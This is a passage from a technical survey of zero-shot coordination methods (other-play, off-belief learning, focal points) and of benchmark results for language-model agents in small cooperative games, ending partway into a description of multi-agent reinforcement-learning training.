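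A pair that always pulls "lever 3" now matches only one time in nine. No renaming affects the 0.9 lever, so the agents learn to pull it. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gets the same result by restricting the network itself, so that renaming the levers in its input renames its choice in the same way.

Other-play picks the policy whose renamed versions do best when paired at random. Hu and colleagues also argue that no learning method can do better. Without labels, a method has no basis for choosing a policy over its renamed versions, so it produces each with equal probability.

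### Off-belief learning

Other-play needs a list of the symmetries, and it prevents only conventions that break one of them. In the card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they use a limited number of hints to tell each other a card's color or rank. One pair may come to treat a rank hint as an instruction to play the card, while another may use color hints for this. Colors and ranks have different roles in the rules, so no symmetry turns one convention into the other. Agents trained with other-play averaged 22.81 out of 25 points with a partner that used rank hints, but 4.05 with one that used color hints.

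*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changes how agents interpret each other's moves. The method starts with a fixed policy π₀, usually one that moves at random. The new policy, π₁, picks the best action at each step, assuming that π₀ chose all the moves so far and π₁ will choose all the moves to come. The assumption about the past is deliberately false. A random player's moves don't depend on what it has seen, so they reveal nothing about its private information. The agent can then rely only on what the environment shows it directly.

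The paper tests this on a game now known as Cat and Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, while a wall blocks Bob's view. Alice can do one of four things:

- end the game, which earns the team 1 point;
- remove the wall, which costs the team 5 points and lets Bob see the animal;
- turn on a light on Bob's side, which is free;
- leave the light off, which is also free.

If Alice hasn't ended the game, Bob can end it for 0.5 points or guess the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

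Off-belief learning solves the game by starting with Bob's choice. If the wall is gone, Bob guesses correctly and the team scores 10 − 5 = 5 points. If the wall is still there, Bob treats the light as random, so a guess has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, and he ends the game for 0.5. Alice expects 5 points from removing the wall, 1 from ending the game and 0.5 from either setting of the light, so she removes the wall.

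In all ten self-play runs of Hu and colleagues' experiment, the agents learned to use the light, but in some runs "on" meant the cat and in others it meant the dog. In cross-play, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10. Agents trained with off-belief learning scored 5 with every partner. Training Alice for a partner that acts at random would not have worked, because such a Bob would often choose wrongly even when he could see the animal. Removing the wall would then score about −4.8 on average, so Alice would end the game.

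For a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in how agents choose, off-belief learning has exactly one solution, so separate runs should agree. The proof requires that agents take turns. If two agents call heads or tails at the same time, they have no past moves to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Designers can split such a step into two turns and hide the first move from the second agent, but the order of the turns may change the policy.

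The method can also be repeated, with π₁ taking the place of π₀. Agents at level 2 interpret a move as coming from a sensible partner instead of a random one, and each further level adds another step of reasoning about the partner. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi:

| | With its own training partner | With agents from other runs | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
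| SAD, a self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents used different networks, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Level 1 shows how well a pair can play without conventions. It scores about 3 points lower with its own partner, but its score barely drops when it plays with a partner it hasn't trained with.

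Agents that meet repeatedly lose more by avoiding conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a ten-round version of Cat and Dog. Removing the wall every time earns 50 points. If instead Alice uses the light in the first round and Bob guesses what it means, that round is worth 0 on average. But if both see the result, they know which code to use from then on and earn 90 points over the other nine rounds. An agent that treats all earlier signals as random, as level 1 does, can't learn the code.

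### A convention for choosing conventions

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the designers' problem. Two Dec-POMDPs are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their agents, states, actions and observations, with all corresponding probabilities and rewards equal. In the label-free coordination game, each designer receives a randomly renamed version of the same Dec-POMDP, trains a whole team on it and contributes one agent. The designers' score is how well these agents do together.

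Other-play is not always the best method in this game. Suppose two agents choose between two levers in each of two rounds, earning 1 point for a match and losing 1 for a mismatch. They see each other's first choice before the second round. The first round is a guess, worth 0 on average. If the agents match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan earns 0.5 on average, the best possible under other-play's objective. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues found that other-play learned the two plans about equally often, so paired agents from separate runs average about 0.

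They fixed this by adding a tie-breaking function, which ranks the equally good policies. In their experiments, a neural network with random weights supplied the ranking. Each designer trains several teams, up to 32 in the experiments, and keeps the one the network ranks highest. They proved that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free game.

But the designers must all use the same tie-breaking function, and a particular set of random weights is as arbitrary as a particular lever. The best solution to the problem as defined is therefore a convention agreed in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the definition does not achieve its purpose. They suggest letting designers share high-level ideas but not random seeds, parameters or code, though they admit that the distinction between an idea and a detail is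 vague.

Two copies of one language model violate this restriction, since they share every parameter. Models from different companies formally satisfy it, but they have learned from overlapping text, which contains many small precedents about what "on" means or what a function should return. Treutlein and colleagues allow that a natural bias shared by all the designers, such as a preference for simple plans, could reasonably break ties. With that bias, both agents in the two-round game would repeat their choice. Pretraining may give language models many such biases without anyone agreeing on them.

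### Names

Other-play and off-belief learning were built for agents that start with random weights, learn separately and get no information from names. The last premise is part of the Dec-POMDP itself. If we rename "light on" to "action 2" throughout, every policy has a renamed counterpart with the same value, so nothing that depends only on the structure of the Dec-POMDP can favor "on means cat" over "on means dog". Putting the names into the observations doesn't help, because we can rename observations too.

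A language model can use a function's name to predict what the function returns, but a Dec-POMDP treats all names alike. If the helper in the coding pair has to write a function called is_prime, the main writer can be fairly confident that it returns true or false. A function called primes_up_to probably returns a list. The coding tasks use the name aux, which doesn't indicate what the function returns.

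Names help only if both agents interpret them the same way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* describes models that order the animals and the light settings, then pair them up. "Cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically, and "on" comes first in the phrase "on or off", so on means cat. But a computer usually represents off as 0 and on as 1, which would make off mean cat. Translating the game can also change the answer, because the German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). Two agents using the same website in different languages could easily choose different pairings for this reason.

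Names can even create a coordination problem where the Dec-POMDP has none. In another game from the same paper, one lever is worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and a big red arrow marks a different lever. Under both self-play and other-play, the obvious choice is the 1.01-point lever. But an agent that can read also has a reason to pull the lever with the arrow, so it has to work out which reason its partner will find more convincing.

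### What shared weights change

The joint policy of two copies of one model is still a product of their individual policies, provided the software draws their responses separately. Since the best joint policy needs no randomness, the highest achievable value is the same for copies as for unrelated agents. Shared training affects which joint policy a team ends up with.

This assumes that the copies can act differently when they need to. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which they can't. Each of n agents picks 0 or 1, and the team earns a point only if the first half of the agents all pick one number and the second half all pick the other. If all the agents must follow the same policy and nothing distinguishes them, they can do no better than each toss a fair coin, which succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ. That is one half for two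 agents and 1 in 128 for eight. Two coding agents with identical prompts face the same difficulty if one has to write the helper function and the other the main one.

Training may not fix this. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that if no small change to a shared policy improves the result, then no agent can improve the result by changing its own policy alone. If one of the coding agents always writes the helper while the other still tosses a coin, they succeed half the time, as before, and they can do better only if both change, in different directions.

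A few words in the prompts solve the problem. An instruction such as "You write the helper" becomes part of one agent's local history, so the same network can respond differently in each role.

Calling two agents "the same model" may mean that they have similar policies, that their random choices are linked, or that they know they are alike. These properties have quite different effects.

Agents with similar policies tend to do the same thing in the same situation, even if they don't know their policies are similar and each makes its random choices separately.

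Random choices are linked if, for example, the software gives two copies the same prompt and random seed, so that both produce the same response. The joint probability of their responses is then no longer the product of the individual probabilities, unless the model includes the seed as something both agents observe. Oliehoek and Amato call a shared source of randomness a correlation device. It can't raise the best possible value for agents that remember everything, but it can help agents that forget. For example, if two copies of the forgetful coding agent from earlier must both run the tests and then both submit, they succeed 1 time in 16 with separate coins and 1 time in 4 with a shared coin.

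Common knowledge of similarity changes how agents can reason. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) represents similarity by b, the probability an agent assigns to its partner making the same change of plan it is considering. If the two agents speeding up the report page both read the instruction as agent 1 did, switching to the new data format together earns 10, keeping the old one together earns 4, and a mismatch earns 0. Both currently plan to keep the old format, and an agent that takes its partner's plan as fixed will do so. If the agent instead thinks that, if it switches, its partner will too with probability b, then switching earns 10b on average and keeping the old format earns 4, so it should switch if b is above 0.4.

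For exact copies, b is 1. According to the paper, exact copies must have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt, so a helper and a main writer with different prompts don't qualify. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), which studies agents that observe how similar they are, conjectures that it could be enough for agents to learn that their policies came from similar training. But a language-model agent's only evidence of this may be a sentence in its prompt.

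### How alike is alike enough

Cat and Dog shows how much similarity a pair needs. Let m be the probability that Bob reads the light the way Alice means it. If Alice signals and Bob guesses, the team expects

10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10

Removing the wall earns 5 points for certain, so Alice should signal with the light only if m is above 0.75. By Bob's turn, the wall can no longer be removed. His alternative to guessing is to end the game for 0.5 points, so he should guess if m is above 0.525. If m is 0.6, Bob should guess even though Alice should not have signaled.

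Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of a model that uses the code "on means cat" with probability p and the opposite code otherwise, and that each chooses independently. They match if both use the first code or both use the second, so the probability that they match is m = p² + (1 − p)².

| Probability p of the preferred code | Probability m of a match | Expected points from signalling |
|---|---|---|
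| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 3.6 |
| 0.854 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 8.1 |

A model can signal to its own copy only if it favors one code more than about 85.4 percent of the time, so favoring it 80 percent of the time is not enough.

For two different models that use "on means cat" with probabilities p and q,

m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and the expected score simplifies to 10(2p − 1)(2q − 1). Even if Alice's model always uses the same code, Bob's model must read it that way more than 75 percent of the time. If the two models favor opposite codes, each with probability 0.95, both average 8.1 with their own copies and −8.1 with each other. Nobody could tell from the two self-play scores that this pair would fail.

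The second formula can also apply to copies, because identical weights produce identical probabilities only for identical text, and Alice and Bob receive different prompts. A model that favors "on means cat" when it sends a signal may favor "on means dog" when it reads one. Both formulas assume that Alice uses one of the two codes. Some models turn the light on for either animal, and then guessing earns 0 on average.

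### Focal points

People often coordinate without any agreement. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random choices would match 1 percent of the time, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points, because they stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. The papers on other-play and off-belief learning deliberately exclude focal points, because they depend on what the players know from outside the game.

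A pretrained model knows a lot from outside the game. If the ten levers are numbered, for example, two copies may both favor lever 1. If each copy pulls lever 1 with probability p, they match about p² of the time, so p must exceed about 0.95 for them to do better than the sure 0.9.

Aharon and colleagues describe focal points with a salience function, which scores how much each way of coordinating stands out to a player. They note that guaranteeing a single focal point takes strong assumptions, namely that the players have the same salience function, compatible ways of turning its scores into choices, and the same rule for ties. Language models trained on overlapping text are likely to have similar salience functions, but the overlap doesn't guarantee the other two conditions.

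Each agent also has to expect its partner to use the focal point. Suppose Alice and Bob both use "on means cat" with probability 0.95, but Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to read the signal either way. She removes the wall and the team earns 5, when signalling would have earned 8.1 on average. If Bob instead favors the opposite code and Alice assumes he thinks as she does, she signals and the team loses 8.1 on average. Alice finds her code equally natural in both cases, so she can't use that feeling to predict what Bob will do.

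Aharon and colleagues build on experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham that help separate shared habits from expectations about a partner. Some participants picked an answer from a list, others guessed what another participant would pick, and others tried to choose the same answer as a partner. The coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If 8 out of 10 people choose one answer and 2 choose another, the index is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9), or about 0.64.

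When people simply pick, they can match only through similar habits; trying to match also lets them use what they expect of each other. When the task was simply to pick, the language models matched each other more often than people did, but their lead narrowed when the instructions were to guess or coordinate. This suggests that the models' agreement came more from similar habits than from reasoning about a partner.

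## Tests of language-model agents in coordination games

If language models coordinate mainly through shared habits, they should do well where those habits coincide and badly where they must work out what a partner will do. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues test models that play small games from a written description alone. Earlier tests, such as the 2023 benchmark LLM-Coordination, used larger games like Hanabi, where a low score may come from poor planning as much as from poor coordination.

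Small games also make the results easier to interpret. The Dec-POMDP gives the score that better play would earn, so a pair's lower score is evidence about the agents. To test the Dec-POMDP itself, researchers can change a game's wording but keep its probabilities and rewards. The Dec-POMDP is then unchanged, so if agents play differently, they are responding to something it leaves out.

### Nine games

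All nine games have two players and one shared reward:

- Cat and Dog, where Alice can signal with a light for free or pay 5 points to remove the wall;
- a ten-round version, with two levers in place of the animals and a square and a circle in place of the light settings;
- a harder ten-round version, where Alice presses one of two buttons and a fixed mapping, unknown to both players, determines which signal Bob sees;
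- Tiny Hanabi, where each player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. If both play B they earn 8 points whatever their cards. To be sure of 10, the first player has to reveal its card through its move, and only one code works every time;
- Tiny Hanabi Fixed, which changes the payoffs so that two codes work equally well;
- Narrow Tunnel, where two agents swap ends of a tunnel that has room for only one of them in the middle;
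- Brittle Bridge, where both agents cross a bridge that collapses, at a cost of 1,000 points, if they are on it together for more than one turn in a row;
- Permuted Levers, with five equal levers and ten rounds, where each player sees the levers in its own random numbering;
- a matrix game, where one player picks a row and the other a column of an 11 × 11 grid, and several cells are worth 1 point.

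A text agent reads the rules, its role and what has happened so far, and answers with one action at a time. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a Python program with a policy for each role. The program is therefore an explicit joint policy. The researchers could only estimate a text agent's policy, by asking it for a move many times in the same situation.

In self-play, a text agent plays with the same model in the other role, and a code agent's program plays both roles. The researchers also paired programs that the same model had written on separate occasions, and paired agents based on different models. In the prompts, they told the agents that their partners would be made independently and that they should aim for a good score with such partners.

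Five models wrote programs: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. Because of the cost, only GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast played all nine games as text agents, and only in self-play. An episode counted as a failure if the score was at or below a set threshold, such as 0 in Cat and Dog. At least one of the two models failed in 14 percent or more of episodes in every game except the tunnel and the permuted levers.

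### Cat and Dog without training

Strangers can earn 5 points in Cat and Dog by removing the wall, but text agents based on different models averaged well below that. Gemini 3 Pro always used the code "on means cat", which worked well with copies of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini turned on the light for a cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light switched on is an active warning and so naturally means a dog. It wrongly guessed dog, which lost the team 10 points, and never considered ending the game for 0.5 points.

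Hayler and colleagues estimated the text agents' policies by asking them for a move 100 times in each situation. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral-14B turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time and otherwise usually turned on the light too.

Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the best strategy for playing with a stranger. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they ended the game if they could see only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is about 70 times as large as Qwen3-14B, played much worse. The smaller models' choices became far worse when the researchers turned off their reasoning.

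The researchers then told each agent that its partner was an identical copy of itself. This could have helped, because a model that favors one code more than about 85 percent of the time should signal to its copy. But GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75 percent of cases to about 5 percent. It acted as though it and its copy shared a code, yet it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not infer the animal from the light. If Bob guesses whenever the wall is still there, the expected score falls from 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also got worse, removing the wall after seeing a dog only about half the time, down from over 95 percent.

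The programs were more consistent, at least within some models. The table gives average scores in Cat and Dog:

| | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

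The middle column is rough because it comes from only three pairs of programs per model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro seem to choose the same code nearly every time they write a program, but they still lose points with other partners. Claude Opus 4.5 often contradicted itself. GPT-5.2's programs agreed with each other, but with the same weights it had no consistent code as a text agent.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

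An appendix repeats the test with newer models at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes to itself before answering. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Alice removed the wall:

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Grok 4.5 | 26 | 46 | 49 |

More reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 5 but hurt the older GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's average score in self-play fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often imagined a convention and expected its partner to share it. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores also varied with effort, but the differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although it is a more capable model.

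In a later set of matches, Gemini 3.1 Pro played Alice 20 times with four different partners, and the team scored exactly 5 every time, which is possible only by removing the wall. The previous version, Gemini 3 Pro, had signaled with the light instead. A model's strategy in this game can therefore change completely between releases, and its general ability doesn't reliably predict which way the strategy will change.

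All of this evidence concerns the agents, not the Dec-POMDP. The agents wrongly assumed that their partners shared an arbitrary code.

### The same game in other words

To test the effect of names, Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light. The GPT models then removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Translating the whole game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game immediately when playing Alice. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and GPT-5 mini kept sending signals that carried no information.

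A prediction based on the Dec-POMDP would be the same for all these versions. The small models' results also cast doubt on how well they understood the original game. An agent that removed the wall because it had no agreed code with its partner would have had the same reason to remove it with red and blue lights.

Names helped most in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Two codes work equally well in that game, so a method that ignores names can only get the safe 8 points. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5. The models had mostly matched A with card 1 and C with card 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. Names helped less in Cat and Dog because the two settings of a light have no single obvious order, unlike letters and numbers.

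In the original Tiny Hanabi, the same habit hurt coordination. The only code that always scores 10 has the first player play C with card 1 and A with card 2, the reverse of alphabetical order. GPT-5.2 found this code. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which A stands for card 1 and B for card 2, and described this code as natural. It scores 9 on average if both players use it. Each program does well when it plays both roles, but a player using one misreads a partner using the other. Pairs of programs by different models averaged 6.5, less than the 8 they could have scored by always playing B. Viewed as a Dec-POMDP, this game should have been the easier of the two for strangers, because it has a single best joint policy.

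The researchers built two more games in which one option has a distinctive label and another pays slightly more. One is the lever game with the big red arrow, where a different lever pays 1.01 points. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on what the partner is likely to do. Suppose the lever with the arrow pays 1 point, and the partner pulls it with probability q and the 1.01-point lever otherwise. Pulling the lever with the arrow is then better whenever q is greater than 1.01 × (1 − q), or above about 0.502, so predicting the partner's choice matters much more than the extra 0.01 points.

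The other game has four rows, A to D, and four columns, 1 to 4. Only Alice knows which column is active. She picks a row, and Bob must then pick the active column. The pair earns 1 point with the alphabetical code, in which row A means column 1, row B means column 2 and so on. A different code, in which row A means column 3, earns 1.01. A player that switches to the better code without its partner gives up 1 point for a possible gain of 0.01. Claude Opus 4.5 used the alphabetical code in only three of its six programs, so those programs couldn't have coordinated reliably even with each other.

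### Hints that resemble their targets

Names also helped when an action resembled the thing it referred to. In Hint-Guess, each player has a hand of cards, each marked with a number and a letter, and both players can see both hands. One card in the guesser's hand is the target, and only the hinter knows which. The hinter shows one of its own cards, and the pair scores if the guesser picks the target.

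Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. If the target is 1A, the hinter shows 1A. If the target is 2B, the hinter shows 3C, which has nothing in common with 2B. The guesser can infer that the target is 2B because a hinter that meant 1A would have shown 1A. People usually play this way and score about 0.75 on average across random hands.

Text agents based on four different models did about as well as people and used the same strategies. In prepared examples, they always gave the hint a person would give when the answer depended on an exact match, on similarity or on exclusion alone. When they had to combine similarity with exclusion, they did so 94 percent of the time and won 92 percent of the games.

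A few failures happened because models overcomplicated the hints. In one game, Grok 4.1 Fast showed 1B to indicate 1B, but GPT-5.4 decided that an optimal code would give that card another meaning and guessed 1A. Code agents routinely overcomplicated hints too. Their programs typically sorted both hands and matched cards by position, and none used exclusion. Writing a complete policy in advance seems to encourage models to design a code, while answering one hint at a time seems to encourage them to read it as a person would. Hayler and colleagues report the same tendency across their games but caution that the two kinds of agent aren't directly comparable.

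In a game of reduced Hanabi, with three colors, three ranks and a single life, GPT-5.2 assumed, as experienced human players do, that its partner would give hints only about cards that would be useful. Gemini 3 Pro did not follow this habit and pointed out two cards of rank 1, one of which duplicated a card already on the table. GPT-5.2 played the duplicate, and the game ended with a score of zero. Language models scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that agents trained by reinforcement learning reach in this version.

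### A solution that learning algorithms missed

Language models did better than some trained agents in the trampoline-tiger game. Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and he doesn't know which. Alice knows, and can jump or stay put. Bob sees what she does, then decides whether to pull the lever. The pair earns a small reward if Alice jumps and Bob releases the trampoline.

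Alice shouldn't jump if Bob never pulls the lever, and Bob has no reason to pull it if Alice never jumps. Neither can gain by changing alone, so an algorithm that improves one policy at a time can get stuck with both players doing nothing. A 2022 paper by Hu and other researchers found that MAPPO and QMIX, two widely used algorithms for multi-agent reinforcement learning, ended up with this result in most cases. Programs written by several language models found the better plan, in which Alice jumps only if there is a trampoline and Bob takes her jump as a sign that it is safe to pull.

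Hayler and colleagues did not rerun MAPPO and QMIX, and comparing those algorithms with language models is uneven. The language models read the rules and could consider changing both policies at once, while the learning algorithms had only the rewards from trial games. The language models may also have read about this game, or about Cat and Dog, during pretraining. A planner that compared all joint policies would find the solution easily, so failing to find it is a weakness of particular learning algorithms, not of the Dec-POMDP.

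### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues propose a counterpart to other-play for agents that work from prompts. They call it a coordination-friendly definition, a short statement of general principles that separate developers could all add to their prompts. The version they wrote by hand rules out any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different signaling code would have worked equally well, and whether two players in the same position could have swapped roles.

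The definition solved the problem in Cat and Dog. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in all 16 ways. With the definition, every pairing scored 5 in every game, compared with an average of 3.3 without it. Examples of good play from three other games raised the average to 4.3, but that gain may be due to chance because each pairing played only five games. The scores of programs by different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5. Cat and Dog is a favorable test, though, because the definition nearly describes the mistake that agents make in this game.

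The other games gave mixed results. The table shows how often text agents failed in self-play, as a percentage of episodes:

| | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten rounds | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Ten rounds, hidden mapping | 8 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21 | 3 | 20 | 13 |
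| Brittle Bridge | 14 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Permuted Levers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Matrix game | 34 | 3 | 22 | 16 |

A lower failure rate can come with a lower score. In the ten-round game, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the definition and 50 with it, and GPT-5.2's average fell from 82.7 to 50. With the definition, both models took the safe 5 points in every round and never developed a code, as agents trained with off-belief learning would.

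On the bridge, by contrast, Grok 4.1 Fast failed more often with the definition, because each agent tended to wait for the other to go first. But its average score improved from about −150 to −16, because the bridge no longer collapsed. A slow crossing and a collapse both count as failures, but the penalty for a slow crossing is a tiny fraction of the penalty for a collapse.

Hayler and colleagues would rather have agents coordinate too little than rely on codes their partners don't share, but whether that is wise depends on the partner. In the ten-round game, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast lost almost half their points with the definition, which prevented a failure in one episode out of 25. The definition raised the average for programs written by different models from 25 to 36 in the same game. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, however, it lowered their average from 9.5, which they had reached thanks to alphabetical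 order, to 7.1, below the safe option's score.

The Dec-POMDP definition doesn't specify which arbitrary codes an agent's partners are likely to share anyway. Under it, the code in Tiny Hanabi Fixed is just as arbitrary as the one in Cat and Dog. An agent can tell the two codes apart only by knowing how other language models respond to letters, numbers and lights.

A program also searched for a better definition. It started with five candidates, and GPT-5.4 repeatedly proposed changes, such as adding, removing or rewording a principle. To test each candidate, Grok 4.1 Fast wrote policies for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, a critic revised any that broke the candidate's principles, and the program scored the policies in cross-play. The program kept the candidates that no other candidate beat on both games. After 20 rounds, it had produced a one-sentence definition about a third as long as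 the hand-written one. Under this definition, agents should choose actions that would still be reasonable if their partner read the situation in any of several plausible ways.

This sentence helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the hand-written definition did, even when Grok played as a text agent, a setting the search had never tested. Pairs of different models gained a little. For models other than Grok, programs written separately by the same model did not gain. Neither definition improved text agents' scores in the small version of Hanabi.

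### Choosing from a list

Unlike Cat and Dog, the questions that Aharon and colleagues used have no safe option for agents that don't know what their partner will do, so an agent scores only by choosing the same answer as its partner. They gave more than 20 models 28 questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments, 90 times each, with the answers in three random orders. Their main score is the coordination index multiplied by the number of answers on the list. Random choices score about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five answers scores 5.

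People in Nottingham scored 2.18 when they tried to match a partner's answers. Llama models scored 2.50 among themselves, and Qwen models scored 2.14. But a mixed group of seven models from three families did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham questions. Mixing families lowers the score because the most common answers differ from family to family.

One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida. The models tended to choose the first answer, sometimes with the explanation that another language model would probably do the same. If each agent's list is shuffled independently, two agents that both pick the first of five answers match only one time in five, no better than choosing at random.

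Models also base their choices on different features than people do. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to pick 2000, the start of a new millennium, while many models picked 1979, the only prime number. The prime would be a good focal point among agents that all choose primes, but it would fail with a human partner.

Additional reasoning did not reliably help here either. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote long justifications and then picked the first answer anyway. The models did better when told that they and their partner came from Nottingham and should choose what people there would like. On a question about times of the week, nearly all of them then chose Saturday night, and their score rose to 4.74. The instruction seems to have worked by giving every model the same person to imagine. It did not help with the five places. Asking for the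 option most unlike the others worked better there, because nearly all the models then chose Ontario, the only one in Canada.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a bargaining game, which isn't a Dec-POMDP because the players' interests partly conflict. Two players divide a set of disks without communicating, and both lose points on any disk they assign differently. With the plain instructions, GPT-oss-120B and the smaller GPT-oss-20B each earned about 28.5 points on average when paired with recorded human moves. Their human partners earned 32.0 with the larger model but only 18.8 with the smaller one. In this game the larger model did coordinate better, but more reasoning again made no consistent difference.

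### Two halves of a maze

In all of these games, agents can tell each other little or nothing. But in *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), two agents can talk freely as they look for a way through a 6 × 6 maze in which about 30 percent of the cells are walls. Each agent has a map with roughly half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. They have to agree on every move, and they have up to 50 turns. The rules don't say how to describe a cell or a move. Afterward, another language model reads the conversation and extracts the route.

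For comparison, each of the 32 models also solved mazes alone, with either the full map or both partial maps. The paired task is close to the situation in Pynadath and Tambe's theorem on free communication. An agent can send its whole 36-symbol map in one message, and the shortest route usually takes seven to nine moves, which leaves plenty of turns for agreeing. The best joint policy for a pair should therefore do as well as a single agent with both partial maps.

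Almost every model did reliably worse when paired with a copy of itself than it did alone. Pairs of GPT-5 agents solved 97 percent of the mazes, compared with 66 percent for pairs of OpenAI's o3, 23 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini could find its way through mazes alone. Performance dropped the most for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and for GPT-5 the gap had nearly disappeared at this maze size. The prompt also told agents that the game was timed and to hurry, which may have discouraged them from exchanging maps first. In some games, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 split up to explore separately, which the scoring program couldn't handle, so their result understates what they did.

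Many of the failures occurred because the agents used different conventions. In one game, a Grok 3 agent gave coordinates as row then column, but another agent with the same weights read them as column then row. Neither noticed until they disagreed about a wall, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. A sentence stating the order would have prevented the confusion.

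Stronger agents tended to say how they would refer to cells. o3's first message typically defined a coordinate system, gave the starting position and asked for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini explained the symbols on its map but didn't say how it would refer to cells. Davidson and colleagues found that pairs that had established common ground, by agreeing on the start and goal and combining their maps, got further through the maze. This is only a correlation, and they used other language models to judge which pairs had established common ground.

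The main score measures how much of the distance to the goal a pair covers. Pairs of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In a more direct test, Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only the opening message before a GPT-4.1 mini agent took over from it. That one message substantially improved the result, even though o3 had seen only half the map and so couldn't have given away the route. When o3 instead joined after two weaker agents had started talking, it helped less the longer they had talked. By then it tended to copy their way of describing the maze instead of proposing a better one.

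## Training teams of language models with the Dec-POMDP

None of the pairs in those games and mazes had practiced together, but models can get that practice through reinforcement learning. Several research groups have used it to train teams of language models since 2025, mostly with two small models and a reward that a program can compute.

### One update, step by step

Liu and colleagues named their 2025 algorithm Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization, or MAGRPO. It extends GRPO, a common method for training single models, which draws several responses to one prompt and makes the above-average ones more probable. For a task with one turn, MAGRPO works like this:

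1. The program picks a task and gives each agent its prompt.
2. Each agent writes G responses to its own prompt, without seeing what the others write.
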